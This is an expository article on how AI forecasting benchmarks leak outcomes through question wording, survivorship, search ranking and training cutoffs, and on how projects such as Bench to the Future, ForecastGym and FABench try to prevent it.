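A model using information about how the question set was built should forecast 51%, while a forecaster at t0 should have forecast 5%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this bias as a limitation. Including equal numbers of Yes and No answers removes the advantage of simply leaning towards Yes, but the wording of the questions still contains clues to the answers.

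Excessive detail can give away a question's answer. One Daily Oracle question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model can guess that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Daily Oracle questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, but they call this judgment "inherently subjective" and say that the field needs better measures.

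Questions written to have the answer No can be just as revealing. One is whether the prosecution's key witness in the 2024 New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen", which is strange wording unless the writer knew the witness was Cohen. Some multiple-choice options are also easy to eliminate. The options for the rise in Apple's share price over the first half of 2024 are 149.5%, just over 19%, 9.7% and 27%, and 149.5% is implausible for such a large company.

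Other questions require no forecasting. Dai and colleagues' examples include how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. This question should have been excluded by one of the seven criteria, which rules out questions whose answers could have been known before the article appeared. When four people applied this criterion to 60 questions, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa of 0.02). Kappa can also be low when nearly every question gets the same mark, so this figure alone does not show that the criterion is unworkable.

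Later news also leaves out companies that failed. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, and a model that generates questions from later articles is unlikely to write one about the company's third-quarter revenue. In 2024 that was a sensible question, and the correct answer would have been $0. Paleka and colleagues compare this to survivorship bias in finance, where the record of surviving funds makes investing look safer than it was. Similarly, a model that never predicts a company's failure looks more accurate than it is.

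### How much the wording reveals

To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that could not have read about the test events. They trained it on earlier questions with their answers, then tested it on later ones without giving it any articles. They also balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

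The paper describes the Daily Oracle result in two ways. The main text gives an accuracy of over 80% on yes-or-no questions, and the appendix gives up to 80% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%. Either result is far above chance. With the pipeline rebuilt using a newer model and better prompts, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 55%, more than twice the rate for guessing. The classifier reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

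DeBERTa may have learned some legitimate patterns, such as that incumbents usually win. But these patterns also help on Metaculus and Manifold questions, so the gap between its results on those platforms and on Daily Oracle is better evidence of leakage than the 80% figure alone. Because the yes-or-no questions were balanced, the result also suggests that having equal numbers of Yes and No answers does not prevent leakage.

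### Editing the answer out

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a training set called OpenForesight from news articles and filtered it much more heavily. Two of them, Goel and Geiping, had also worked on the critique with Paleka. OpenForesight's questions ask for a short answer, usually a name or a place, instead of a Yes or No.

| Step | Questions left |
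|---|---|
| Written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Article clearly settles the question | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaks reworded or discarded | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types removed, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions selected as the best contained the answer word for word, although the prompt included an instruction to avoid this. A second model resolved about 90% of these cases by replacing the revealing details with generic wording or rejecting the question. A search for the exact text of the answer removed the rest. The whole step reduced the number of questions by only about 4%.

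An exact text search cannot find paraphrases or information that a question only implies. One of Chandak and colleagues' example questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The text does not mention Yulia Svyrydenko, the correct answer. But they supply the model only with news from at least a month before the resolution date, so its news stops in June, while the question reveals that Ukraine will have a new prime minister in July.

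They also tested how leaks affect training. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved forecasting, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

Newspapers report some events late, so the answer may have been public before the article's date. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the earliest date each answer was known, then checked the remaining questions by hand. This left 302 of 1,000 questions. A later benchmark built with the same method, *FutureSim* (2026), started from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and kept 330 questions. Even strict filtering cannot add the missing questions about things that never happened.

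### Choosing questions without the outcome

The most direct remedy is to write questions while the events are still open and save them for later backtests. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at FutureSearch did this. Around the end of September 2025, the team's agents wrote 14,073 questions about events due by 31 December. Other agents discarded those that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. The answers came in January 2026, after every deadline had passed.

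Of these questions, 29% resolved Yes, close to the rate of about 30% on Metaculus. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a sample of 500 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms had a Yes rate of 15%. In FABench, 62% of questions resolved Yes. A high rate is only a warning sign, because the rate also depends on the question format. For example, splitting "Who will win?" into one question per candidate produces many No answers.

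Some questions are poor even when they are written in advance. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. Knowing that institutions are slow is real forecasting knowledge, but a set with many such questions mostly tests that one insight.

It can also be hard to establish that something did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents that resolved the questions got this one wrong, because finding nothing in a web search does not prove that nothing happened. Bosse and colleagues estimate from an expert's check of 100 questions that about 5% of the resolutions are wrong and about 4% of the questions should be annulled. Dropping every question where a non-event is hard to verify would remove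 No answers and bring back the bias of news-based sets.

The other drawback is that these questions took more than three months to resolve and are already too old to test a model such as Claude Fable 5, whose training data runs to January 2026.

A researcher who writes questions after the outcomes are known can still choose the events without using those outcomes. Central banks, statistics offices and companies publish calendars of coming announcements, and FABench takes some of its events from calendars published before t0. A company about to fail is still on such a calendar, but this prevents survivorship bias only if the researcher keeps the question when the announcement never comes. Calendars also omit unscheduled events such as coups, resignations and accidents.

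For numerical questions, setting the threshold by a fixed rule, as in the UK growth question, keeps the outcome from influencing the threshold. But whoever chooses the rule could already know the results. Even a rule chosen in good faith can produce a set in which most questions have the same answer. If each question asks whether a company's earnings will exceed last year's, and profits rise at almost every company, most of the questions resolve Yes.

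Researchers can also add an altered copy of each question that resolves the other way. A copy of the Detroit question might name a different street. A model then gains no advantage by leaning towards Yes, but both versions are still too specific, and the model may be able to tell which is the original. Paleka and colleagues call this an incomplete fix. Daily Oracle's paired Yes and No questions are a form of this fix, and DeBERTa could still guess most of the answers.

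### When a shared flaw changes the ranking

Chandak and colleagues argue that late reporting makes some questions easier but should not affect comparisons between models. The same defence is available for most flaws in a question set, because all the models answer the same questions. If each model's Brier score improves by some gain from the flaw, then for models A and B

measured difference = honest difference − (A's gain − B's gain)

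A flaw in the question set does not change the ranking of systems if they all gain equally from it. Paleka and colleagues accept that this may hold for questions with trivial answers, but warn that some systems may exploit a flaw more than others. In the AIA Forecaster backtest, for example, leaked web pages helped gpt-oss-120b more than the other models.

With a biased question set, the ranking can change even if no model tries to exploit anything. Suppose that every event has a 30% chance, and that A always says 30% while B always says 50%. B scores 0.25 on any set. If a share y of the questions resolve Yes, A scores

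0.49y + 0.09(1 − y) = 0.09 + 0.4y

On a representative set, y is 0.3 and A wins with a score of 0.21. Once more than 40% of the questions resolve Yes, B wins despite being the worse forecaster. The share reaches 40% when events that occur are only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a question as events that don't. Real models lean towards Yes to differing degrees. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, the models' average forecasts ranged from 37 to 42%, while 29% of the questions resolved Yes.

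Models may also have different information about the test itself. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in the company's Codex software, which adds the date of the run to the prompt. Those models could deduce that a question had settled early more easily than a model that saw only the forecast date.

The gains are likely to differ most between models when one has trained on questions from the same pipeline as the test. Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on OpenForesight, then tested it on their 302 questions, which came from different newspapers but were mostly produced the same way. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and some of that lead could come from familiarity with the pipeline's wording. But the trained model also had the highest accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, whose questions are written differently, so it probably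 learned more than that wording.

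## Pages and search results saved before the outcome

Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the outcomes were known, so the outcomes could not influence the questions. FutureSearch, where they work, also collects evidence in advance. While a question is open, the company saves web pages that a forecaster might want to read. After the event, models search the saved pages as if the question were still open. The first run takes as long as a live test because the event has to happen first. Later runs take hours, and nobody can have edited the saved pages to reflect what happened.

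*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) collected news articles for 130 questions as they opened, between October and December 2024, using AskNews, a service that crawls news sites. Two later projects are much larger. FutureSearch's Bench to the Future stores web pages that a model can search, and ForecastGym, from November 2026, stores search results.

### Three editions of Bench to the Future

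In *Bench to the Future* (2025), Wildman, Bosse and colleagues gave each question a stored collection of tens of thousands of web pages. They planned to keep adding questions as training cutoffs advanced, and two larger editions have followed:

| Edition | First results | Questions | Forecast dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF | June 2025 | 299 | Spring 2025 |
| BTF-2 | April 2026 | 1,417 | October 2025 |
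| BTF-3 | Summer 2026 | 2,386 | Late April and May 2026 |

The first count comes from the paper on BTF-2. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* puts the first edition at only about 150 questions. According to the same post, the company's research agents gather everything they can find on an open question, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses. Most are news articles, and the rest include datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. Nobody knows in advance which pages a future model will look for, so the agents save far more than any one model will use.

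BTF-2 is the best documented edition. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) started with the 1,499 questions written by Bosse and colleagues. They removed 82 for reasons such as ambiguous rules or an answer that was knowable before the question was asked. Each question has an average of about 10,100 stored pages. The paper gives the total as 15 million documents in one place and 16.2 million in another, of which about 8.7 million are unique pages.

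BTF-3 has 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 questions with numerical answers. FutureSearch scores the numerical forecasts with the ranked probability score, an extension of the Brier score, and counts each one three times in the overall result, so they make up 16% of the questions but 36% of the score. The set has changed since its release, and Epoch AI still describes an earlier version with 1,907 questions, 392 of them numerical. Scores from different months may therefore come from different sets of questions.

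### One BTF-2 question

One question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university lecturers, would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven days and starting between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count.

Liptay and colleagues published the full record of how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this question. The agent searched for the union's ultimatum and read stored articles about the talks. At one point it concluded that the warning strike had already settled the question as Yes, but then it noticed the start date and searched for signs of a second strike. It found that the union's president had threatened a "total" next phase and that the union's council was about to meet. It forecast 72%, and the latest news in its notes is from 21 October.

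The council suspended the strike on 22 October. The union signed an agreement with the government in December, and the question resolved No, which gave the agent a Brier score of 0.52. A web search today would find both events, but the stored pages contained neither.

The example also shows that the snapshot sets the forecast date. The question's window opened on 15 October, but the agent had news from almost a week later. Two more days of saved pages would have included the suspension and made the question much easier.

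### How RetroSearch answers a query

A model searches the saved pages through a system called RetroSearch, which imitates Google. FutureSearch lists its steps:

1. RetroSearch sends the model's query to Serper, a service that returns Google's current results.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and in other archives.
3. It drops every page without a stored copy.
4. A simple language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page, based on the stored text.
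5. RetroSearch returns the list in the format of Google's results.

When the model opens a page, it gets the stored copy. FutureSearch also enforces each question's own cutoff dates on the server, so a model cannot get a later document by requesting it. The new snippets prevent another leak, since Google's own snippets could quote the current version of a page.

Google's current ranking algorithm selects and orders the candidate pages in the first step, so ranking leakage is still possible even though every page is old.

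*Backtesting with LLMs* criticises date-filtered Google searches for leaking later information through edited articles, snippets and "even what results are returned". RetroSearch fixes the first two problems but only part of the third. FutureSearch's announcement of the BTF-2 dataset describes the stored pages as "guaranteeing no leakage of the future". That is true of the pages' text, but their ranking can still leak information. Nobody seems to have measured how much it leaks in RetroSearch. The effect is probably small, because Cole and colleagues tested a different service with stored pages and found only a slight preference for items that later became prominent.

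Live ranking can also make the search worse. If Google's results for a query are now mostly articles about the outcome, RetroSearch drops those articles and returns a short list, even if its database contains many suitable pages. Google's results also change, so two models tested months apart can get different lists for the same query. The announcement's claim that any new agent "faces the same information environment" therefore holds only for the contents of the pages.

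The missing pages seem to do little harm overall. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested RetroSearch on 89 web research tasks and found that agents did about as well with it as on the live web. Skilled people had worked out the answers to these tasks, which were not forecasts, so the result provides little evidence about hindsight in the search ranking.

A model can also search the stored pages without any live service. Ma and colleagues point out that the model in FutureSim, for example, has no network access and searches an offline collection of news. This keeps today's search rankings from affecting the results, but the results are then limited by the quality of the offline search engine.

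### Separating research from judgment

Liptay and colleagues gave four agents the same short prompt, without advice on how to forecast. Each agent could search and read for up to ten rounds, and typically read 5 to 20 pages in full. The researchers then took away the search tool and gave the same models summaries that Bosse and colleagues had compiled from the live web.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied summaries |
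|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Grok's score in the first test covers only 1,300 questions because of technical failures, while all the other scores cover 1,417. Since 27% of the questions resolved Yes, a forecaster who always gave a probability of 27% would score about 0.198, and all four models did better than that.

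Opus had a clear lead when it did its own research and lost it when all the models read the same summaries. FutureSearch concludes that Opus is better at research and Gemini is better at judgment. The claim about research is well supported, because Opus got much worse without its own searches and the other three models hardly changed. The evidence for Gemini's better judgment is weaker. When Gemini got the same summaries with a longer prompt containing forecasting advice, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. This improvement is as large as Gemini's lead over Opus in the table, so the lead could depend on the wording of the prompt.

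Leaks through the search ranking could in principle explain Opus's lead, because some models exploit leaks better than others. But if the search results revealed much about the outcomes, the other three models should also have done noticeably better with search than with the summaries. A difference in dates could also explain the lead. A few more days of news can matter a lot, as the strike question shows, so the comparison is fair only if the summaries and the stored pages end at about the same time.

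The paper also divides each Brier score into parts. If b is the share of questions that resolve Yes, then

Brier = calibration − refinement + b(1 − b)

Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, so higher is better. For Opus, the formula gives 0.005 − 0.073 + 0.198 = 0.130, which matches its score apart from rounding. Grok had the best calibration of the four (0.003) but the worst score, because its refinement was only 0.039.

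Stored evidence also lets researchers test the software around a model. FutureSearch ran models on BTF-3 in both its own agent software and the model developers' software. GPT-5.5 did 0.009 better in OpenAI's software. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change in Anthropic's software at high reasoning effort and did 0.007 worse at maximum effort. A team that tested only GPT-5.5 might have switched all its models to their developers' software. Such small differences would be very hard to detect in a live tournament.

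### Why a snapshot goes out of date

A researcher can't move the forecast date of a snapshot, so the training data of a model with a later cutoff may reveal the outcomes of its questions. Ma and colleagues make the same point about replayed questions in general, writing that newer models need new questions or new crawls.

BTF-2 was already too old to test one leading model when its paper appeared in late April 2026, less than four months after the last question resolved. Its questions date from October 2025 and resolved by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff of January 2026, so its training data could contain every answer. Liptay and colleagues write that the model's forecasts "did appear to be using knowledge beyond what was known" in October, and they left it out of the comparison. They give no score or examples, so it is unclear how much this knowledge helped, but the dates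 alone justify excluding the model.

Liptay and colleagues report that by April 2026 most leading models also had cutoffs later than the first edition's questions. Model cutoffs are now catching up with BTF-3's questions too, which is why FutureSearch audited Claude Opus 5 for leakage. Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff of June 2026, fails the strict rule on every question in the set.

Publishing a question set can make the problem worse. The BTF-2 dataset is public and includes each outcome, with an explanation of why the question resolved as it did. A model trained later could learn the answers from the dataset, even for events that hardly anyone reported.

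An expired edition is still useful for testing older models. Years from now, a researcher can still use BTF-2 to compare two prompts for Claude Opus 4.6, because the model's training data will never include the outcomes. But the result will matter less once people have stopped using the model.

### FutureSearch leads its own benchmark

FutureSearch writes the questions, saves the pages and runs the tests, and its own system ranks first. On BTF-2, its system scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the Opus 4.6 agent on the same questions. On BTF-3, it scored 0.116, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 0.120. The company sells forecasts from the agent it ranked on BTF-2. The BTF-2 paper declares no competing interests, although all five authors work for FutureSearch.

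The larger concern is overfitting. FutureSearch developed the winning system using BTF-2, whose answers it knew, and Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the system's accuracy. The system combines several methods, such as averaging repeated runs, correcting the probabilities for past errors and giving the agents forecasts of related questions. Each of these choices could have been fitted to the BTF-2 questions. However, a plain average of four agent runs (two with Opus, one with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4) scored 0.125, and averaging leaves little room for fitting. Combining forecasts can therefore account for nearly half of the lead over Opus.

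The BTF-3 entry also has the advantage of combining several agent runs, including runs of Claude Opus 5, the second-place model. Epoch AI leaves the entry off its chart because it is not a single model. GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning effort setting and the Claude models at a very high one, so the board does not show which model is best at equal effort.

Outside results suggest that FutureSearch's system is good, though not always the best. Its bot placed second of 284 in Metaculus's summer bot tournament and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench in November. FutureSearch writes that a team can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly adjusting its system to improve its score, and it treats live tournaments as the final test.

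The BTF-2 dataset includes a research summary of about 12,000 characters for nearly every question, so other researchers can test a model's judgment without searching. To repeat the research, they have to ask FutureSearch for access to RetroSearch.

### Saving the search results as well

In *ForecastGym* (2026), Tao, Li and Fan removed live ranking by saving what search services returned while the questions were open. They took 150 yes-or-no questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days. They left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, where little is left to forecast. Collection began on 14 September 2026.

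Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries for each question: one for the source that would settle it, one for the latest news, one for how often such events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. Software sent the queries to four commercial search services. Serper returns Google's results, Tavily and Parallel select text for language models, and Exa searches by meaning instead of keywords. If a service's results lacked needed information, the model could send it up to two more queries.

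An *evidence state* is everything collected for one question at one time. The first release has 614 evidence states, between two and seven per question, with about 131,000 search results. After the events, a model reads the states in order and gives a probability at each one without using any live service.

Tao and colleagues write the difference from an ordinary backtest as two formulas. Let S(Q, W) be the results that a search service returns for queries Q when the web is in state W. The forecast date is t, and T is a later date, after the outcome. A backtest with a date filter uses

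date-filtered evidence = { d in S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t }

It searches the later web and keeps each page d whose date is no later than t. ForecastGym uses

recorded evidence = S(Q_t, W_t)

The saved pages and search results come from queries written and sent at time t. Everything in them was public at t, regardless of the date shown on a page, and the ranking is also from t.

The first formula drops undated pages, even if they were public at t, and only 36.8% of the stored documents had a date. It also keeps pages that changed after t, such as a match preview that a sports website later replaced with the result. Some dates are wrong, and 6.7% of the dated documents had a date later than the day the software retrieved them. Many of these were previews that carried the date of the coming event.

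A model can still copy the market price from recorded evidence, as it can in live tests, for example by reading an article that quotes the price. During the replay, the software hides results that show the question's own price. It also hides anything dated later than the evidence state and merges near-duplicates.

### Repeating the searches after the outcome

Tao and colleagues repeated two queries for each of 60 settled questions, with and without each service's own date filter, to see what the filter would have let through. A language model that knew the outcome then marked every result that contained information from after the forecast date, and judged whether those results came close to stating the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash made new forecasts from the filtered results.

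| Search results | Questions with the outcome revealed, no filter | With date filter | Brier score with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper (Google) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No suitable filter | – |

The judge found that the search results Tavily had returned at the time revealed the outcome for 10% of the questions. Gemini's Brier score with these results was 0.224. Most of the flagged cases were false alarms or facts that were already public, such as a review score already above the threshold, so 10% is roughly how often the judge flags a question without real leakage. Even with the best filter, the judge flagged a much higher share of questions.

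Exa's filter removed every result that it dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The filtered figure is two percentage points higher than the unfiltered one, a difference of one question out of 60. This is Exa's ordinary date filter, not the service with stored pages that Cole and colleagues used.

The improvement from 0.224 to 0.080 is striking because Tao and colleagues gave the model an ordinary list of 12 to 16 search results and did not select pages that leaked the answer. El Lahib and colleagues found a similar improvement only on questions with a leaked answer, when the prompt contained only revealing pages. A page with the final score is hard to overlook in a list as short as the one Tao and colleagues used. The questions also contributed, since 44 of the 60 were about sports and culture, where websites publish results quickly and at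 predictable addresses. The rate of leaks could be lower for politics.

The baseline of 0.224 comes from Tavily, so the comparisons with Exa and Serper also reflect differences between the services. This hardly matters for Exa, because its recorded results gave almost the same accuracy as Tavily's on the full set. Serper's recorded results gave clearly worse forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.255 compared with Tavily's 0.218. The drop from 0.224 to 0.194, though not statistically significant, therefore probably understates how much the leaks in Serper's filtered results helped.

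Prophet Arena, the live benchmark from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, has a related audit called the Time-Gated Search Benchmark. It checks searches limited to an earlier date against search results captured at the time. According to Tao and colleagues, Prophet Arena's developers acknowledge that ranking leakage remains and that they can fail to detect leaks. The exported data also leave out the page text, so other researchers cannot use them to replay the exact evidence.

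### Models, markets and search services

With the recorded evidence from Tavily, every model did worse than the market price. These are the Brier scores for the last forecast before each event:

| Forecaster | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
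| Market price | 0.176 | – |

When given no evidence, none of the models beat a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that they had not learned the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues rank a model only on questions that opened after its release, which is the safest rule. GPT-6.1 Sol has a reported cutoff of April but came out on 29 September, so they tested it without ranking it. It scored 0.208, also worse than the market.

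The models were limited to what the search services returned and could not open the full pages or choose their own queries. The strongest models available, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were not tested. The result therefore does not contradict the live tests in which the best systems match or slightly beat the market.

When Gemini had access to the market price, its forecasts differed from that price by about half as much as they did without it. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. As in Dominus's comparison of prompts with and without the price, the model's adjustments to the price made the forecasts less accurate on balance.

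Tao and colleagues looked for causes in the 111 evidence states where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They attribute some of the gap to misreading and nearly three times as much to public information that the models never saw. In one case of missing information, all four services returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies for a new album. The market gave a 99% probability to sales above 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. In an example of misreading, a question about the Panama Canal required more than 225 ships in a week, and the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, compared with 6% in the market.

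A language model that knew the outcomes made these attributions. The decisive fact is easier to pick out in hindsight, so the share attributed to missing information may be too high. But this model first looked for the fact in the evidence that the forecasting model had read, which favours attributing errors to misreading. The ratio is therefore a rough estimate.

Replaying the same questions with evidence from each service gave these results for Gemini:

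| Search service | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.212 |
| Exa | 0.213 |
| Tavily | 0.218 |
| Serper | 0.255 |

The best and worst search services differ by 0.043, compared with 0.027 for the best and worst of the four ranked models. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. This is correct for the set they tested, but each range depends mostly on one outlier. The difference falls to 0.006 for the services without Serper and to 0.003 for the models without Claude Sonnet 5. Serper may have done badly because it returns Google's results without choosing passages for a language model. That disadvantage would shrink if the model could open the pages.

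The ranking of the models also changed with the search service. Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly last with Tavily's results but close to the others with Exa's. Any two services returned largely different pages for the same question, and about four in five addresses came from only one of the four services. A leaderboard based on a single search service may therefore partly measure which model works best with that service. Four models are too few to estimate how often the choice of service would change a ranking.

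Because ForecastGym stores a sequence of states, it can also show how models revise their forecasts. Gemini did slightly better when it could see its previous forecast, the reasons for it and its own notes than when it started afresh at each state. This memory mainly made its forecasts more stable. Without it, Gemini's forecast moved by an average of 8.4 percentage points between states, and only half the moves were in the same direction as the market. With the full memory, the average change was 4.5 points, and 59% of the moves agreed with the market. Removing only the notes changed little (4.9 points and 59%), so most of the stability came from seeing the previous forecast and its reasons. Notes can also preserve mistakes. Before the Norwegian central bank's September decision, all four models kept noting that inflation was easing and lowered their probability of a rate rise, while the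 market's probability rose. The bank raised the rate.

### What nobody saved

Neither approach lets a model research a question exactly as it could have done at the time. In Bench to the Future, the model writes its own queries, but Google's current ranking affects what it finds. ForecastGym preserves the original ranking, but only for queries that another model wrote during collection, so an agent cannot try a better search. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that testing a new way of searching requires collecting new results on questions that are still open.

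A forecast can depend heavily on what the agent searches for. One BTF-2 question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The Opus 4.6 agent made 17 searches about the bill but none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, and forecast 30%. In a second run, it found the summit with a broader query but still forecast only 35%. FutureSearch's own system recognised the summit as a strong reason to pass the bill and forecast 70%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. Bench to the Future can test whether an agent makes such a search, which ForecastGym's replay cannot do.

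Agents could avoid today's search ranking by searching a stored collection offline. Paleka and colleagues suggested a word-count method for this but warned that it could make search worse. In one ForecastGym experiment, Gemini could use BM25, a standard method of this kind, to search all the evidence collected so far on a question. Its Brier score was 0.249, worse than the 0.227 it got when it read all the evidence. The difference fits the warning but was not statistically significant.

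Even a huge collection of saved pages has gaps, and it is hard to tell whether a wrong forecast is due to a missing page or to poor forecasting. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, its forecast was on the wrong side of 50% in all eight runs. They give three possible reasons, which they cannot tell apart: the collection may have lacked the important page, the question may have been too hard for the agent, or an unlikely event may have happened.

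A collection also misses whatever appears between two captures. In ForecastGym, 71% of the web addresses in a question's second evidence state, collected two days after the first, were new. A question accumulated an average of 374 addresses over its lifetime, about three times as many as a single state contained. A snapshot is a fair record of the day it was taken, but it cannot support a forecast made a week later. ForecastGym marks a failed or late collection as missed, because nobody can recover what the service would have returned.

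For the same reason, researchers have to plan the collection before the events. The forecast horizon can be no longer than the time since collection began, which was about two and a half months for BTF-2 and two weeks for ForecastGym's first batch. Questions with longer horizons require a longer wait, during which new models with later cutoffs come out. FutureSearch cannot save past versions of the web retroactively, so a researcher who wants to replay a forecast date before 2025 has to rely on pages that other people happened to keep.

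## Past archives rebuilt after the outcome

Several organisations keep old pages for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web, runs a separate crawl of news sites and records when it captured each page. Wikipedia stores every revision of every article with a timestamp. Monthly dumps of Reddit show when each post appeared. The date in these archives comes from whoever made the copy, so a researcher can choose a past forecast date months afterwards and still know what was public by that date.

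Another approach starts from today's web and has a language model check each page before the forecaster sees it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, rely on it entirely. Five recent projects use one or both approaches:

| Project | Evidence | Who checks the pages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABench | News and Wikipedia archive, today's web | A model that sees neither question nor answer | 287 |
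| Agentic Time Machine | Today's web | Two models that see both | 61 |
| OracleProto | Today's web | A model that sees neither | 300 |
| FutureSim | News archive | Nobody | 330 |
| Hindcast | Reddit archive | Nobody | 216 |

Rebuilding an archive after the outcome doesn't require planning the collection before the events, but a current model can still be tested only on the part of the archive after its training cutoff. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit for backtests that restrict evidence by date, and recommends that researchers list the ways information could still leak in their designs.

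### How FABench rebuilds 1 July 2026

Wang and colleagues released FABench in October 2026, after the outcomes of its questions were public. Their archive holds 20.1 million English news pages captured between September 2025 and 1 July 2026, plus the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles before that date. A captured page was public by 1 July even if the date printed on it is wrong, so nobody has to check each page.

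The archive's search tool ranks pages using BM25, the word-count method, with counts only from documents before t0. A topic's later fame therefore cannot raise a page's rank, though it could in RetroSearch. The same query always returns the same results.

There is still a small risk that the choice of Wikipedia articles reflects an outcome the writer already knew. The articles cover the people, organisations and topics that each question and its sources mention, and Wang and colleagues drew up the list while writing the questions.

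A news archive lacks many company and government pages, so in the standard setting about half of each results list comes from today's web:

1. The software asks Google for results from before 1 July.
2. It rejects 14 prediction-market sites, swaps Wikipedia pages for their old revisions, and downloads the rest.
3. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, strips out menus, adverts, recommended headlines and live widgets.
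4. The same model judges whether the remaining text was public before t0. If the timing is unclear it may search for confirmation, but the forecaster never sees what it finds.
5. The forecaster gets the cleaned text of a page that passes and nothing from a page that fails.

The reviewer in steps 3 and 4 sees the forecast date and the page, including its address, title and date, but not the question or the answer. It passes predictions and plans published before t0 and rejects pages whose timing stays unclear. If the forecaster tries to open a rejected page, it gets the same error as for a page that fails to load, so it can't tell from the error that the page was rejected.

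Step 1 still uses Google's current ranking to pick the candidates. Wang and colleagues criticise RetroSearch for this, but the web half of their own system has the same weakness.

In the runs that used only the web, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. Wang and colleagues tested the reviewer by having 3,087 pages reviewed twice, the second time with more reasoning effort. The two rounds agreed on 95.7% of the pages, and only 14 pages passed the first round but failed the second for disclosing later information. This test measures consistency more than accuracy, because both rounds could miss the same leak, and Wang and colleagues report no check against human labels.

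Even a low rate of missed leaks adds up over many page reviews. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the forecaster, searches led to about 250 page reviews per question. At a rate of 14 misses in 3,087, the model would have seen roughly one page with later information on an average question, though most such pages would not contain the answer.

### What the archive and the web each add

Eight models forecast the questions in four settings: without search, with the archive, with the screened web, and with both. These are their scores on the Brier Index (a constant 50% scores 50):

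| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
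| Average | 53.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 56.4 |

Since 62% of the questions resolved Yes, always forecasting 62% would have scored 51.5. The average model without search scored only slightly better.

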